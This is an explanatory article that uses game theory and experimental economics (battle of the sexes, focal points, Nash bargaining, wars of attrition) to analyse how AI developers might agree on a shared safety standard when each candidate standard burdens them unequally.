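# Distributional Conflict in Agreeing on Shared AI Safety Standards

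## What is being disputed when AI developers try to agree on one safety standard?

An AI safety standard is a rule for how companies may train, test or release artificial intelligence models. Companies that train these models are called developers, and those that train the most capable ones are called frontier developers. Developers can adopt a shared standard by agreement among themselves, through an industry body or under a law. A distributional conflict arises when developers agree that some shared standard would be better than none but disagree about which one, because each candidate would burden some developers more than others. Researchers usually analyse such conflicts with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

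Suppose developer A has a large testing staff and wants a common rule, standard X, that requires many tests before release. Developer B has few testers but can wait, so it wants standard Y, which requires a long pause before release. If each follows its own rule, outsiders cannot compare their results, and neither gets much credit from customers or governments for its caution. Each would therefore rather accept the other's rule than have no common rule.

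Safety standards can require different things. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list safety and security tests during development, a study of likely social effects before release, and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. They say these measures can take staff and money, limit the product, forfeit revenue from systems a developer declines to build, and perhaps forfeit the advantage of being first to market. The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development add outside audits, waiting periods and limits on training. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an initial period of 60 to 90 days in which nobody may use a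 markedly stronger new model to improve later frontier models, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), and Anthropic has delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks.

### Four situations

A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The payoff measures how good the result is for that player overall. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice.

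In pure coordination, the players want to match and do not care which option they match on. Suppose A and B need a common file format for reporting accidents and have two to choose from. Each gets 3 if they use the same format and 0 if they differ. Matching on either format is an equilibrium, and A can settle the choice with one message telling B which format it has picked.

The choice between X and Y is harder. Game theorists call it a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. These are the payoffs:

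| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | A gets 4, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 4 |

A message from A no longer settles anything, because B has a reason to send the opposite message.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to gain at the other's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the name with a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two suspects freedom for confessing while the other stays silent, and the silent one then serves a long sentence. In an example with two AI developers, a safety rule is already in force and either developer can skip the required tests. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip, each gets 1. If only one skips, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Skipping gives a developer more whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0),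 so both skip and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Askell and her co-authors analyse responsible AI development as a collective action problem of roughly this kind. They name five conditions that favour cooperation. One is trust between developers, and the other four concern payoffs: joint compliance brings large gains, a developer that complies alone loses little, one that cheats a complier gains little, and universal cheating hurts everyone badly. But for simplicity they treat responsible development as a yes-or-no matter, which leaves out any dispute over which responsible practice to adopt.

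In the last situation, developers A and B divide a fixed cost. A shared testing laboratory costs 6 a year to run and is worth 5 a year to each developer. Each pledges an amount, and the laboratory opens if the pledges cover the cost; otherwise both keep their money. Any two pledges that add up to exactly 6, with neither above 5, form an equilibrium, such as 3 and 3 or 5 and 1. A developer that pledged less would keep the laboratory shut, and one that pledged more would waste money. Both pledging nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither would pay 6 alone for something worth 5. A and B agree entirely on what to build, but B must pay whatever A saves.

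### What happens if neither gives way

The choice between X and Y has two pure equilibria, in which both developers choose with certainty: both adopt X, or both adopt Y. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

To find the mixed-strategy equilibrium, let q be the probability that B adopts X. Developer A then expects 4q from adopting X and 2(1 − q) from adopting Y. A randomizes only if these are equal, which happens when q = 1/3. By the same reasoning, B is indifferent only if A adopts X with probability 2/3. So each developer adopts the standard it prefers with probability 2/3.

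The developers match on X with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and on Y with the same probability, so they match with a total probability of 4/9. Each developer's expected payoff is 2/9 × 4 + 2/9 × 2 = 4/3, which is less than the 2 it would get by accepting its rival's standard. Most of the loss comes from cases where both developers insist on their own standard, which happens with probability 4/9. The rest comes from cases where each adopts the standard the other wanted, which happens with probability 1/9.

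The probabilities in the mixed equilibrium can represent each developer's uncertainty about what the other will do, so neither has to choose its safety policy at random. The equilibrium is fragile, because if A thinks B is even slightly more likely than 1/3 to adopt X, A's best choice is X for certain. Still, it roughly measures what two developers can lose when they have no way to settle on one option. If they agreed beforehand to toss a coin between X and Y and abide by the result, each would have an expected payoff of 3.

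### Coordination and collaboration

Political scientists have studied the same problem among states, which also have to make joint rules with no authority above them. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, described two reasons why self-interested states would give up deciding alone. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separate decisions lead to a result that all the players like less than another possible one. In a dilemma of common aversions, the players want to avoid the same outcome, such as a collision at a crossroads, but may disagree about which alternative is best. Stein called the remedy for the first dilemma collaboration and the remedy for the second coordination.

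Collaboration needs policing because each party is still tempted to cheat after signing. The parties have to define cheating and be able to spot it quickly. Stein's examples include the SALT agreements on nuclear arms and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up a market. Coordination is self-enforcing, because a party that leaves the common practice hurts itself. A railway that abandons the common gauge, for example, cannot run its trains on its neighbours' tracks. Stein called an agreement self-enforcing only if the harm from leaving is immediate and comes from the departure itself. Other writers also apply the term to agreements that parties keep for fear of later retaliation, which covers many more cases.

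An agreement that is easy to keep may still be hard to reach. Stein's *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article with small changes, gives the example of two cars at a crossroads where neither driver wants to wait. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful", prevents collisions but always favours the same drivers. Letting the car on the right go first prevents collisions equally well, and every driver sometimes benefits. For A and B, alternating between X and Y would give each an average of 3. But taking turns may be a poor option for developers, because they build a testing programme once and use it for years, while drivers meet at crossroads repeatedly.

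The two cases also differ in whether a developer hides breaking the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that skips tests wants to keep it secret. Suppose instead that both developers have adopted X, and B announces that it will switch to Y until A follows. B gives up its payoff of 2 while it waits, and the switch can't influence A unless A knows about it. Stein describes such a defection as a public attempt to force the other side into a different equilibrium, at some loss to the defector.

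*Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal 1985) extends the comparison of the two problems to cases with different numbers of choices, repetitions and players, and different distributions of power among the players. Snidal thought that scholars had come to treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, but found that coordination needs different institutions. The institutions differ in how formal, stable and adaptable they are, and in the part a dominant power plays. For example, an inspectorate that catches developers skipping tests does not help A and B choose between X and Y, and a committee that gets them to choose may have no means of catching developers who skip tests.

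The running example shows how a standard can be both stable and rigid. Once both developers use X, neither gains by switching to Y alone. That would still be true if new research made Y worth 5 to each of them, because the first to switch would get 0 until the other followed.

Snidal offered the coordination model as a complement to the prisoner's dilemma. This seems right for AI, where both problems can arise over the same rule.

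### When a shared standard is not worth having

This assumes that each developer prefers its rival's standard to none. Suppose instead that B gets 3 whenever the two developers differ, perhaps because its customers care little about common rules. B now does better with Y whatever A does, getting 4 rather than 3 if A adopts Y and 3 rather than 2 if A adopts X. A's best response is to adopt Y too, so the only equilibrium is the standard B prefers, because B needs agreement less. If A would also get 3 from differing, both developers keep their own rules, and neither shared standard would leave both better off. *International regulatory interaction*, a paper on how states align their regulations, formally models how much each state wants a match and shows that this determines whether the game is a battle of the sexes, a deadlock or an asymmetric game.

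Stein uses the radio spectrum as an example of a game that changed over time. Countries used to claim and register any free frequency, which worked while there were enough to go around. As the band filled up, some newer states faced having no frequency. They preferred jammed signals to no signal, and they demanded planned allocation instead of first come, first served.

Not all AI developers prefer a common rule to none. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as favouring common standards with outside evaluation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg accepts independent evaluation but resists one pace and one set of rules for the whole industry. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, supports slowing down but is wary of a joint body that would let the large companies lead the rule-making. The battle of the sexes game may describe OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reasonably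 well, but it is doubtful that it describes the whole industry.

Rivalry can also prevent agreement because, as Stein points out, players who care only about their lead over each other have no common interests to protect. Suppose standard X puts developer A ahead by 2, standard Y puts developer B ahead by 2, and having no common standard leaves them level. If each cares only about its lead, A will reject Y and B will reject X, so they will have no common standard. Real developers presumably care about both how well they do and how far ahead they are, but how much weight they give each is an open question.

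### Which standard, who pays and who will comply

People in these disputes often fail to separate three questions: which standard to adopt, who pays for it, and who will comply once it is in force. Who pays can change while the standard stays the same. For example, if standard X gives A 4 units and B 2, A could pay B 1 unit so that each ends up with 3.

A developer that rejects a waiting period might think that tests would do more for safety, object to its own share of the burden, or expect rivals to use their new models in secret. Better monitoring would address only the last concern. 정 reports a warning from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, that large AI companies could use safety as a reason to write rules that favour themselves. This warning is about how rules divide the burden among companies, and a rule that favours large companies might still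 be the safest one on offer.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states trying to cooperate first have to bargain over which deal to make and then usually have to enforce it. They have to bargain because negotiators can write almost any treaty in many ways, and the parties will rank some of the versions differently. Fearon therefore objected to classifying each problem as either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. In Fearon's model, two states hold out until one accepts the deal the other prefers. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal determines what each gets from cooperating.

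Expectations about enforcement affect how states bargain. States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, and may as well hold out forever or sign something they do not intend to keep. Hard bargaining can therefore be a mildly hopeful sign, since it suggests that the parties expect an agreement to last. Serious negotiations also tend to happen where enforcement looks manageable, so people who observe them may conclude that disagreement over terms is generally a bigger obstacle to cooperation than enforcement.

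Developers are in a somewhat different position from the states Fearon wrote about, because they have governments above them. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the industry's slowdown proposals depend on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation. Where developers have to rely on each other, though, the terms they choose affect how well the agreement holds. Fearon found that when two parties would lose equally from a breakdown, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the party with the worse share has more reason to break it. If A and B could cheat on their standard unseen, B would be more tempted under X, and A under Y.

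## Why do focal points weaken when the payoffs are unequal?

Developers who disagree about standards X and Y might still settle on one without bargaining if it stood out, perhaps because a government already used it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who need to match each other's choices can often do so without talking, because one option catches everyone's attention and each person expects the others to choose it. He called such an option a focal point.

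In one of Schelling's examples, a husband and wife lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. Each looks for an obvious place, such as the lost-and-found counter. Each goes there, even if it is dull and far away, because each thinks the other will.

Schelling expected focal points to work even when the two people want different things. Two army commanders who would both rather stop than fight may halt at the same river, although this leaves one with more land. The other may dislike the line but can't expect a better one, because no other line would occur to both of them. Likewise, developer B would do better to accept X if it expected A to adopt it. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) quote Schelling in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*: "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". The argument depends on each player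 caring much more about matching at all than about getting its preferred match.

Schelling also applied the idea of focal points to people who can talk, and *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) sets out the reasoning. Talks with a fixed deadline have a last moment when nobody has time to reply, so the parties must choose as if they could not communicate. If both know which option they would settle on at that moment, neither will accept anything worse earlier.

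An option can stand out because of its payoffs, as an equal split does, or because of a label, such as its name, colour or position. People may choose an equal split because they like fairness, but few care whether an option is called X or Y. Most experimenters testing Schelling's idea therefore vary the labels.

### A difference of ten cents

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that labels lose much of their effect when the payoffs differ even slightly. In an unpaid pilot, they asked people in Chicago to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower, then world famous, and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Two players would get $100 each if they chose the same building and nothing otherwise. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) reports that 90% chose the Sears Tower.

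The experimenters then made the payoffs unequal. Meeting at the Sears Tower now gave player 1 $100 and player 2 $101, and meeting at the AT&T Building gave them the reverse. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to 61% among player 1s and 58% among player 2s. When the larger payoff was $110, the shares were 50% and 47%.

The paid experiments used the letters X and Y. *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* reprints the instructions, which told players that they would never learn whom they had played and that matching was in both players' interest. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen player 1 would match a randomly chosen player 2.

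| Both choose X: players 1 and 2 get | Both choose Y: players 1 and 2 get | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | $5.10 and $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | $6 and $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | $10 and $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Players facing a ten-cent difference in payoffs matched less than half the time, which is worse than if each had tossed a coin. They failed because most player 1s chose X, which was better for player 2, and most player 2s chose Y, which was better for player 1. Conflict over payoffs can therefore prevent a match even when players are willing to give way. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players in both roles chose their own favourite.

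### Would higher stakes or less information help?

An extra ten cents on top of five dollars may seem too little for players to think hard about. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, suspected that players would focus more on the focal point if they had more to gain from matching. Each of 288 students at the University of East Anglia received two slips of paper, marked A and B, and put one in an envelope. In the equal games, matching paid each player £0.50, £5 or £15, depending on the group. In the unequal games, one player got a fifth more than the other, for example £18 and £15.

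With equal payoffs, the chance of a match was 75% at the lowest stake, 72% at the middle one and 96% at the highest. With unequal payoffs, it was about 50% at every stake. Raising the stakes scaled up both the reward for matching and the difference between the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the reward grew. Results with £18 at stake are also a weak guide to decisions worth billions.

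Unequal payoffs weakened focal points somewhat less in a more natural setting. In a 2013 experiment that Isoni and colleagues summarise in their review, two players sat at opposite sides of an on-screen table that held two valuable discs. Each player secretly claimed one or more discs, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games each disc lay near one player, which suggested an obvious division. In others, both discs were the same distance from both players.

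When the discs had equal value, players could expect to earn 84% of the available money if each had a disc nearby, compared with 47% if the discs were equally distant. With discs worth 6 and 5, nearness still raised the figure from 49% to 65%. With discs worth 8 and 3, it rose from 46% to 51%, and with discs worth 10 and 1, the positions made no significant difference. These results support Schelling more than the X and Y games do, perhaps because people are used to taking whatever is closest to them.

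Players in these experiments know exactly what each outcome is worth to both sides. People outside a laboratory usually do not, and the printed payoffs may have drawn too much attention to the conflict. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* by hiding some of the payoffs. Some players knew only their own payoffs, so they could not tell whether the other player wanted the same disc. They matched no more often than players who could see the conflict, and possibly less often. It seems they could not ignore their private information, even though it did not help them match. When neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom, nearness helped more, but players still did worse than in games without conflict.

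A focal point is therefore unlikely to work as well as it would if there were no conflict, even when it is unclear who bears the cost of a standard. A developer that knows its own costs may act on them even if it doesn't know its rivals' costs.

Focal points weaken more when players prefer different options than when one player simply ends up with less. The "pizza night" game, which Isoni and colleagues also describe, separates these two problems. A husband and wife must choose between two pizza restaurants without talking, and it is common knowledge that the wife will enjoy the meal more at either one. Players matched less often in this game than when payoffs were equal, but more often than when each preferred a different option. This was true even when one player got 17 and the other 4. If this pattern carries over to safety standards, two developers will find it easier to match when every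 candidate rule burdens the same developer more than when each developer is burdened less by a different rule.

### How players may be reasoning

These results have two main explanations. One is level-k reasoning, in which each player predicts what a less sophisticated player would do and chooses the best reply. A level-0 player acts on whatever stands out, and may exist only in other players' minds. A level-1 player replies to level 0, a level-2 player replies to level 1, and so on.

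In Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's version of the level-k model, a level-0 player leans towards the option that pays them more and uses the label only to break ties. If payoffs are equal, level 0 leans towards the salient label, X, so level 1 chooses X, and so do players at all higher levels. Once payoffs differ, players no longer use the label in their reasoning.

Suppose a level-0 player chooses their own favourite with probability 0.53. A level-1 player 1 in the ten-cent game then expects player 2 to choose X with probability 0.53. Choosing X is worth 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 on average, and choosing Y is worth 0.47 × $5.10, or about $2.40, so player 1 gives way and chooses X. If the larger payoff is $6 instead, Y is worth 0.47 × $6 = $2.82, so player 1 holds out for Y. Player 2 reasons the same way with the options reversed. Level-2 players do the opposite of level-1 players, but as long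 as level 1 is the most common type, most people will give way over ten cents and hold out over a dollar, which matches the table.

In team reasoning, players ask "What should we do?", look for the rule that would be best for both if both followed it, and then do their part. When the options are X and Y, "choose the one that stands out" is a good rule because it guarantees a match if both players see that X stands out, while "choose your own favourite" guarantees a failure. Ten cents is trivial beside the $5 that both would lose by failing to match, so team reasoners should choose X whether the payoffs are equal or slightly unequal, but players did so only when the payoffs were equal.

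Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri point out that team reasoning, as its proponents define it, applies only where payoff differences are negligible, because otherwise one rule is rarely best for everybody. This restriction accounts for its failure in the $10 game, but hardly for its failure in the ten-cent game.

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, studied players' reasoning more directly. They put 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg into pairs, and each pair had to match the choice of another pair. Each student first sent their partner a suggested choice and a written argument for it. The students had a reason to argue well because the computer randomly picked one partner's final decision to count for the pair. Three research assistants classified the messages.

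The chance of a match fell from 93% with equal payoffs to 49% with a slight difference. When payoffs were equal, students' messages about how others would choose nearly always started from the labels. When payoffs were unequal, fewer than 11% of such messages in the X and Y games mentioned labels as a starting point, and most were based on the assumption that a naive player would go for the higher payoff. One student facing a slight difference, at level 2 in the theory's terms, suggested taking the better deal because the other pair would think four cents not worth fighting over and would give in.

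The same study is a reason for caution about focal points even without conflict. In a game with three equally valuable slices of a pie, one of them a different colour, the chance of a match was only 44%, compared with 89% in the 2008 experiments. Van Elten and Penczynski added symbols such as a dollar sign to the slices, which gave some players another cue to follow.

Rojo Arjona and colleagues made a focal point more conspicuous, and neither theory explains the result. They used pies with one red slice and either one, two, six or ten white ones. The red slice stands out more as the number of white slices grows, but under both theories this should not change players' choices, because they have already noticed it. About 20% more players chose red with eleven slices than with two, both when payoffs were equal and when the players had opposite favourites. Conflict still reduced the number choosing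 red. Extra prominence also made little difference in most games where one option was more unequal than another or had a larger total payoff, and real standards probably differ in both ways.

### An equal compromise that is nobody's favourite

Adding a third option gives a sharper test of the two theories. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) had 126 students at the University of Trento play eighteen games, each with three options that had no distinctive labels. Each option was a circle showing the payoffs in euros for "you" and "the other", and players who chose different circles got nothing. The players didn't see any results until the end.

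In one game the options were (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 8), where the first number is player 1's payoff in euros and the second is player 2's. Each of the first two options is better than the third for at least one player and worse for neither. But they are mirror images, so the players have no basis for choosing between them. If both pick one of these two at random, they will match half the time and expect €4.75 each. If both pick the third option, they are certain to get €9 and €8, so team reasoners should choose it. Level-k reasoners above level 0 should not, because a level-1 player picks the option that pays them €10, and a level-2 player expects this and picks the option that pays the other player €10.

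Only 5.6% chose it, as level-k reasoning would suggest. But when the experimenters raised player 2's payoff from 8 to 9, making the third option equal, 69% chose it. These are the results for that pair of games and six others:

| The two mirror-image options | The third option | Players choosing the third option |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | 1.6% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 8) | 5.6% |
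| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 8) | 43.7% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | 69.0% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (10, 10) | 97.6% |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 88.9% |
| (12, 9) and (9, 12) | (11, 10) | 69.0% |
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | (12, 9) | 19.8% |

Level-k reasoning does not explain the choice of (9, 9), even if players dislike inequality. A level-1 player would have to prefer (9, 9) to getting 10 while the other player gets 9, which means giving up a euro just to avoid being ahead. Team reasoning has the opposite problem, because it recommends the third option in every row. Faillo and colleagues concluded that people use both kinds of reasoning and that the game affects which one they use. People seem more likely to reason as a team when the best joint option pays both players equally, and less likely when both alternatives offer better payoffs.

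For developers stuck between X and Y, this suggests looking for a third standard that burdens both about equally. It need not be either side's first choice, and the (11, 10) row suggests that it need not be perfectly equal if the alternatives are more lopsided. It may even work when it gives neither side more than the worse of the two alternatives would. In one of the 2008 pie games, 83% of players chose a distinctively coloured (5, 5) slice when the other slices were (10, 5) and (5, 10), though it gave neither player more than their worse alternative. The colour had much less effect when the slice was unequal. Only 29% chose a coloured (7, 5) slice when the others were (6, 5) and (5, 6), and 7% chose it when the others were (6, 7) and (7, 6). A standard that stands out but puts more of the burden on one side may have the same weakness.

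Still, players can fail to match even when most of them choose the compromise. If 69% of players in each role choose it and the rest divide evenly between the other two options, two randomly chosen players will match only about 52% of the time. If 88.9% choose it, they will match about 80% of the time.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as equal. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments by Alvin Roth and co-authors in which two people bargained over 100 points. Each point gave a player a one per cent chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes had different values. Players who knew only their own prize often split the points 50:50. When both knew both prizes, they often gave more points to the player with the smaller prize, so that their expected winnings were equal. Both divisions are equal in some sense, and the choice between them depended largely on whether the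 player with the smaller prize knew that the prizes differed. A safety standard could likewise treat developers equally by requiring the same tests of them all or by imposing the same costs on them all, and a developer with unusually high costs has good reason to point this out.

People from different countries may also respond to different cues. In a 2014 experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing, covered in the same review, most participants chose an equal option over two unequal ones when no label stood out. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a label on an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly to a label on the equal one.

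### What changes when people can talk or learn

Most of these experiments tested students who made one anonymous choice in each game without speaking to the other player. Frontier AI developers are few, know one another and can negotiate for months. They also decide through boards and committees, which may help them coordinate a little. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found in 2019 that pairs deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff differences were small.

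Letting one player speak can nearly solve the problem. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and co-authors, matching gave one player 600 points and the other 200. With neither messages nor a first mover, pairs reached player 1's favourite outcome 19% of the time. When player 1 could send a non-binding message saying what they intended to do, the figure was 96%. It was 62% when player 1 chose first, even though player 2 could not see the choice. Singling out a player may therefore work better than singling out an option, but announcements may not single out A or B, since both can make them.

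In Isoni and colleagues' 2014 version of the disc experiment, players had 90 seconds to make and change claims that both could see, so each could respond to the other. If both claimed the same disc, the standoff lasted until one withdrew or time ran out and both got nothing, according to the American Economic Association's summary. The players rarely left a disc unclaimed, and they then tried to make the division as equal as possible. The position of the discs mattered mainly for who got the larger share when several divisions were equally good on both counts. Schelling had expected the cues that work without communication to work in open bargaining too, but here they mattered much less than claiming every disc and dividing them equally.

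An outside authority can also make an option stand out. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler studied a property dispute, holding the law's penalties and legitimacy constant. A legal rule changed what people did only when the dispute involved some need to coordinate. A government that named one safety standard might therefore have some influence before it punished anyone, if developers already wanted to use the same standard.

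Repetition also seems to help. Isoni and colleagues mention a 2012 experiment by Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter in which players had only rough information about the payoffs, were paired with a series of strangers and saw the result after each round. They gradually learned to match on the option with the distinctive label. People may be able to learn even without seeing results. Rojo Arjona and colleagues showed some people pies with different numbers of slices and others only one kind of pie. Nobody learned how they had done until the end, but the first group chose the red slice more often in almost all the games. They chose it about as often with two slices as with eleven, which suggests that they noticed red was useful in the pies where this was obvious and applied the idea to the others.

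## How does bargaining over costs differ from coordination?

Developers negotiating over a safety standard can propose compromises, wait for the other side to give in, or threaten to walk away. Fearon treats the battle of the sexes as only a minimal model of bargaining. The game leaves out that bargaining takes time and that neither side knows how little the other would accept.

### Dividing six units

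Standards X and Y each produce 6 units in total, 4 for one developer and 2 for the other. If A and B can also pay each other, they can divide the 6 units however they like, so they have countless possible divisions to choose from instead of two.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash described bargaining between two people in terms of the payoffs they could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach no agreement. He then listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The players should waste nothing, and players in identical positions should get identical payoffs. The result should not depend on the units used to measure payoffs, and removing an option the players would not have chosen should not change what they choose. Only one rule meets all these conditions, and it picks the division that maximises the product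 of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose disagreement leaves both developers with nothing. If A gets *a* and B gets 6 − *a*, the product of their payoffs is *a*(6 − *a*). This product is 8 when A gets 4 and B gets 2, and reaches its maximum of 9 when each gets 3.

Now suppose that A would get 1 without an agreement, perhaps because some customers already trust its own tests. The product becomes (*a* − 1)(6 − *a*), which is highest when A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. A quicker way to find this answer is to give each developer what it would get without an agreement, then split the remaining 5 units equally. In general, A gets 3 plus half the difference between its disagreement payoff and B's.

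A therefore gains half a unit from an alternative it never uses. The same alternative would matter much less if A and B only had to match. A would still adopt Y if it expected B to, because Y would give it 2 and the alternative only 1. X and Y would therefore both remain stable, and A and B could still use a label to choose between them.

Labels don't affect Nash's calculation. Even if X were the obvious choice because a government used it, B could offer to accept X in return for a payment of 1, and A would rather pay than have no agreement. But how a problem looks does have some influence on real bargainers. Nash's condition about units implies that the players in Alvin Roth's experiments should have split their lottery points 50:50 whatever the prizes were worth, but players who knew what both prizes were worth often split them differently.

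### Offers, patience and threats

Nash's conditions identify an outcome without describing how anyone would reach it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies players who take turns making offers.

Suppose a unit received one round later is worth only 0.9 units now, and let *p* be the most that the player making an offer can keep. The other player will make the next offer if it refuses, so it will accept anything worth at least 0.9*p*. Then *p* = 6 − 0.9*p*, so the first player keeps about 3.16 and the other gets 2.84. If a round's delay reduces the value by only 1%, the division is 3.02 and 2.98. Binmore and colleagues proved that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks will break down.

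Unequal patience matters even if the rounds are very short. If B discounts the future twice as fast as A, the division approaches 4 for A and 2 for B. B might be a start-up that has to release a product before its money runs out. It would then accept standard X without compensation.

The result also depends on choosing the right disagreement point. If A gets its 1 unit while the talks continue, A can expect 3.5. But if A could get that unit only by leaving the talks for good, and impatience were the only reason to settle, A's threat to leave would not be credible, because A would give up about 3 units to get 1. The division would stay near 3 and 3 unless A's alternative was worth more than 3.

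Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where players can make threats. A threat can benefit the player who makes it even if carrying it out would hurt both sides, as long as it would hurt the other side more. If A could commit itself to a response that would leave A 1 unit worse off and B 2 units worse off if the talks failed, the solution would move from 3 units each to 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B. B has to believe the threat, though, and A would not want to carry it out.

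A party can also threaten to settle for a poorer agreement. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, describes a negotiator who has a favourite deal and makes a binding commitment to one that both sides like less unless the other side accepts the favourite. Developer A might commit to a bare accident-reporting rule unless B accepted X. Both outcomes would count as cooperation, so a study that recorded only whether the parties cooperated would miss the conflict.

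### Waiting for the other side to give in

Developers can't always divide costs finely. Suppose A and B cannot pay each other and must choose standard X or Y without changing it. Each developer now receives a yearly payoff of 4 under its preferred standard, 2 under the other one, and nothing until they agree. Either developer can concede at any moment. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, and it is the bargaining stage of Fearon's model.

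Let *r* be the rate at which both developers discount the future. An income of 1 a year forever is worth 1/*r* today, which is 10 if *r* is 0.1 and 2 if *r* is 0.5. Getting its preferred standard is worth an extra 2 a year to a developer, or 2/*r* today. While it waits, a developer forgoes the 2 a year it could have had by conceding.

In the equilibrium where A and B behave alike, neither knows when the other will concede, and each is always indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If B concedes at a rate of *h* per year, A expects waiting to gain it *h* × 2/*r* per year and lose it 2 per year. These are equal when *h* = *r*. The same reasoning applies to B, so each developer concedes at rate *r*, and the standoff ends at rate 2*r*. The expected delay is 1/(2*r*), which is one year if *r* is 0.5 and five years if *r* is 0.1.

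Patient developers wait longer to agree, but they mind each year's delay less, so they lose the same share of the value as impatient ones. Each developer is indifferent between waiting and conceding at once, so the game is worth 2/*r* to each of them, or 4/*r* together. An immediate agreement would have been worth 6/*r*, so they lose a third of the value at any discount rate. The longer delay is still worse for the public, which would face the risks of having no shared standard for five years instead of one.

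The gap between the two standards affects both the delay and the share lost, as the same calculation shows for three pairs of payoffs:

| Yearly payoff from the preferred standard and the other one | Expected delay if *r* = 0.5 | Expected delay if *r* = 0.1 | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.4 years | 2 years | one sixth |
| 4 and 2 | 1 year | 5 years | one third |
| 5 and 1 | 4 years | 20 years | two thirds |

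Developers might settle a temporary rule sooner than a permanent one, unless they expect the temporary rule to set the terms for its successor. Suppose the benefits of a shared standard will end on a fixed date and the developers don't discount the future before then. With payoffs of 4 and 2, the expected delay is a third of the time available, or four months if that date is one year away and two years if it is six years away.

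### Why patience can delay an agreement

Political scientists had generally argued that states cooperate more easily when they care more about the future, because the threat of losing future benefits stops them from cheating. Fearon agreed that patience makes agreements easier to enforce, but argued that it also gives states a reason to hold out for better terms.

Both effects appear in the running example. Suppose B has accepted X and gets 2 a year from it. By cheating, B could get 5 a year for two years before A noticed, after which the agreement would collapse and B would get nothing. If *r* is 0.5, complying is worth 4 and cheating is worth about 6.3, so B cheats. A would cheat on Y for the same reason, so neither agreement would last. If *r* is 0.1, complying is worth 20 and cheating only about 9, so both agreements would hold, but A and B can expect to spend five years deciding which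 one to adopt.

Faster detection doesn't have this drawback. If each developer could spot cheating within six months, both agreements would hold even with *r* at 0.5, and the expected delay would be only one year.

Long delays are possible in Fearon's model but not certain. In one of his examples, failure to agree is harmful, winning is about 20% better than conceding, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time.

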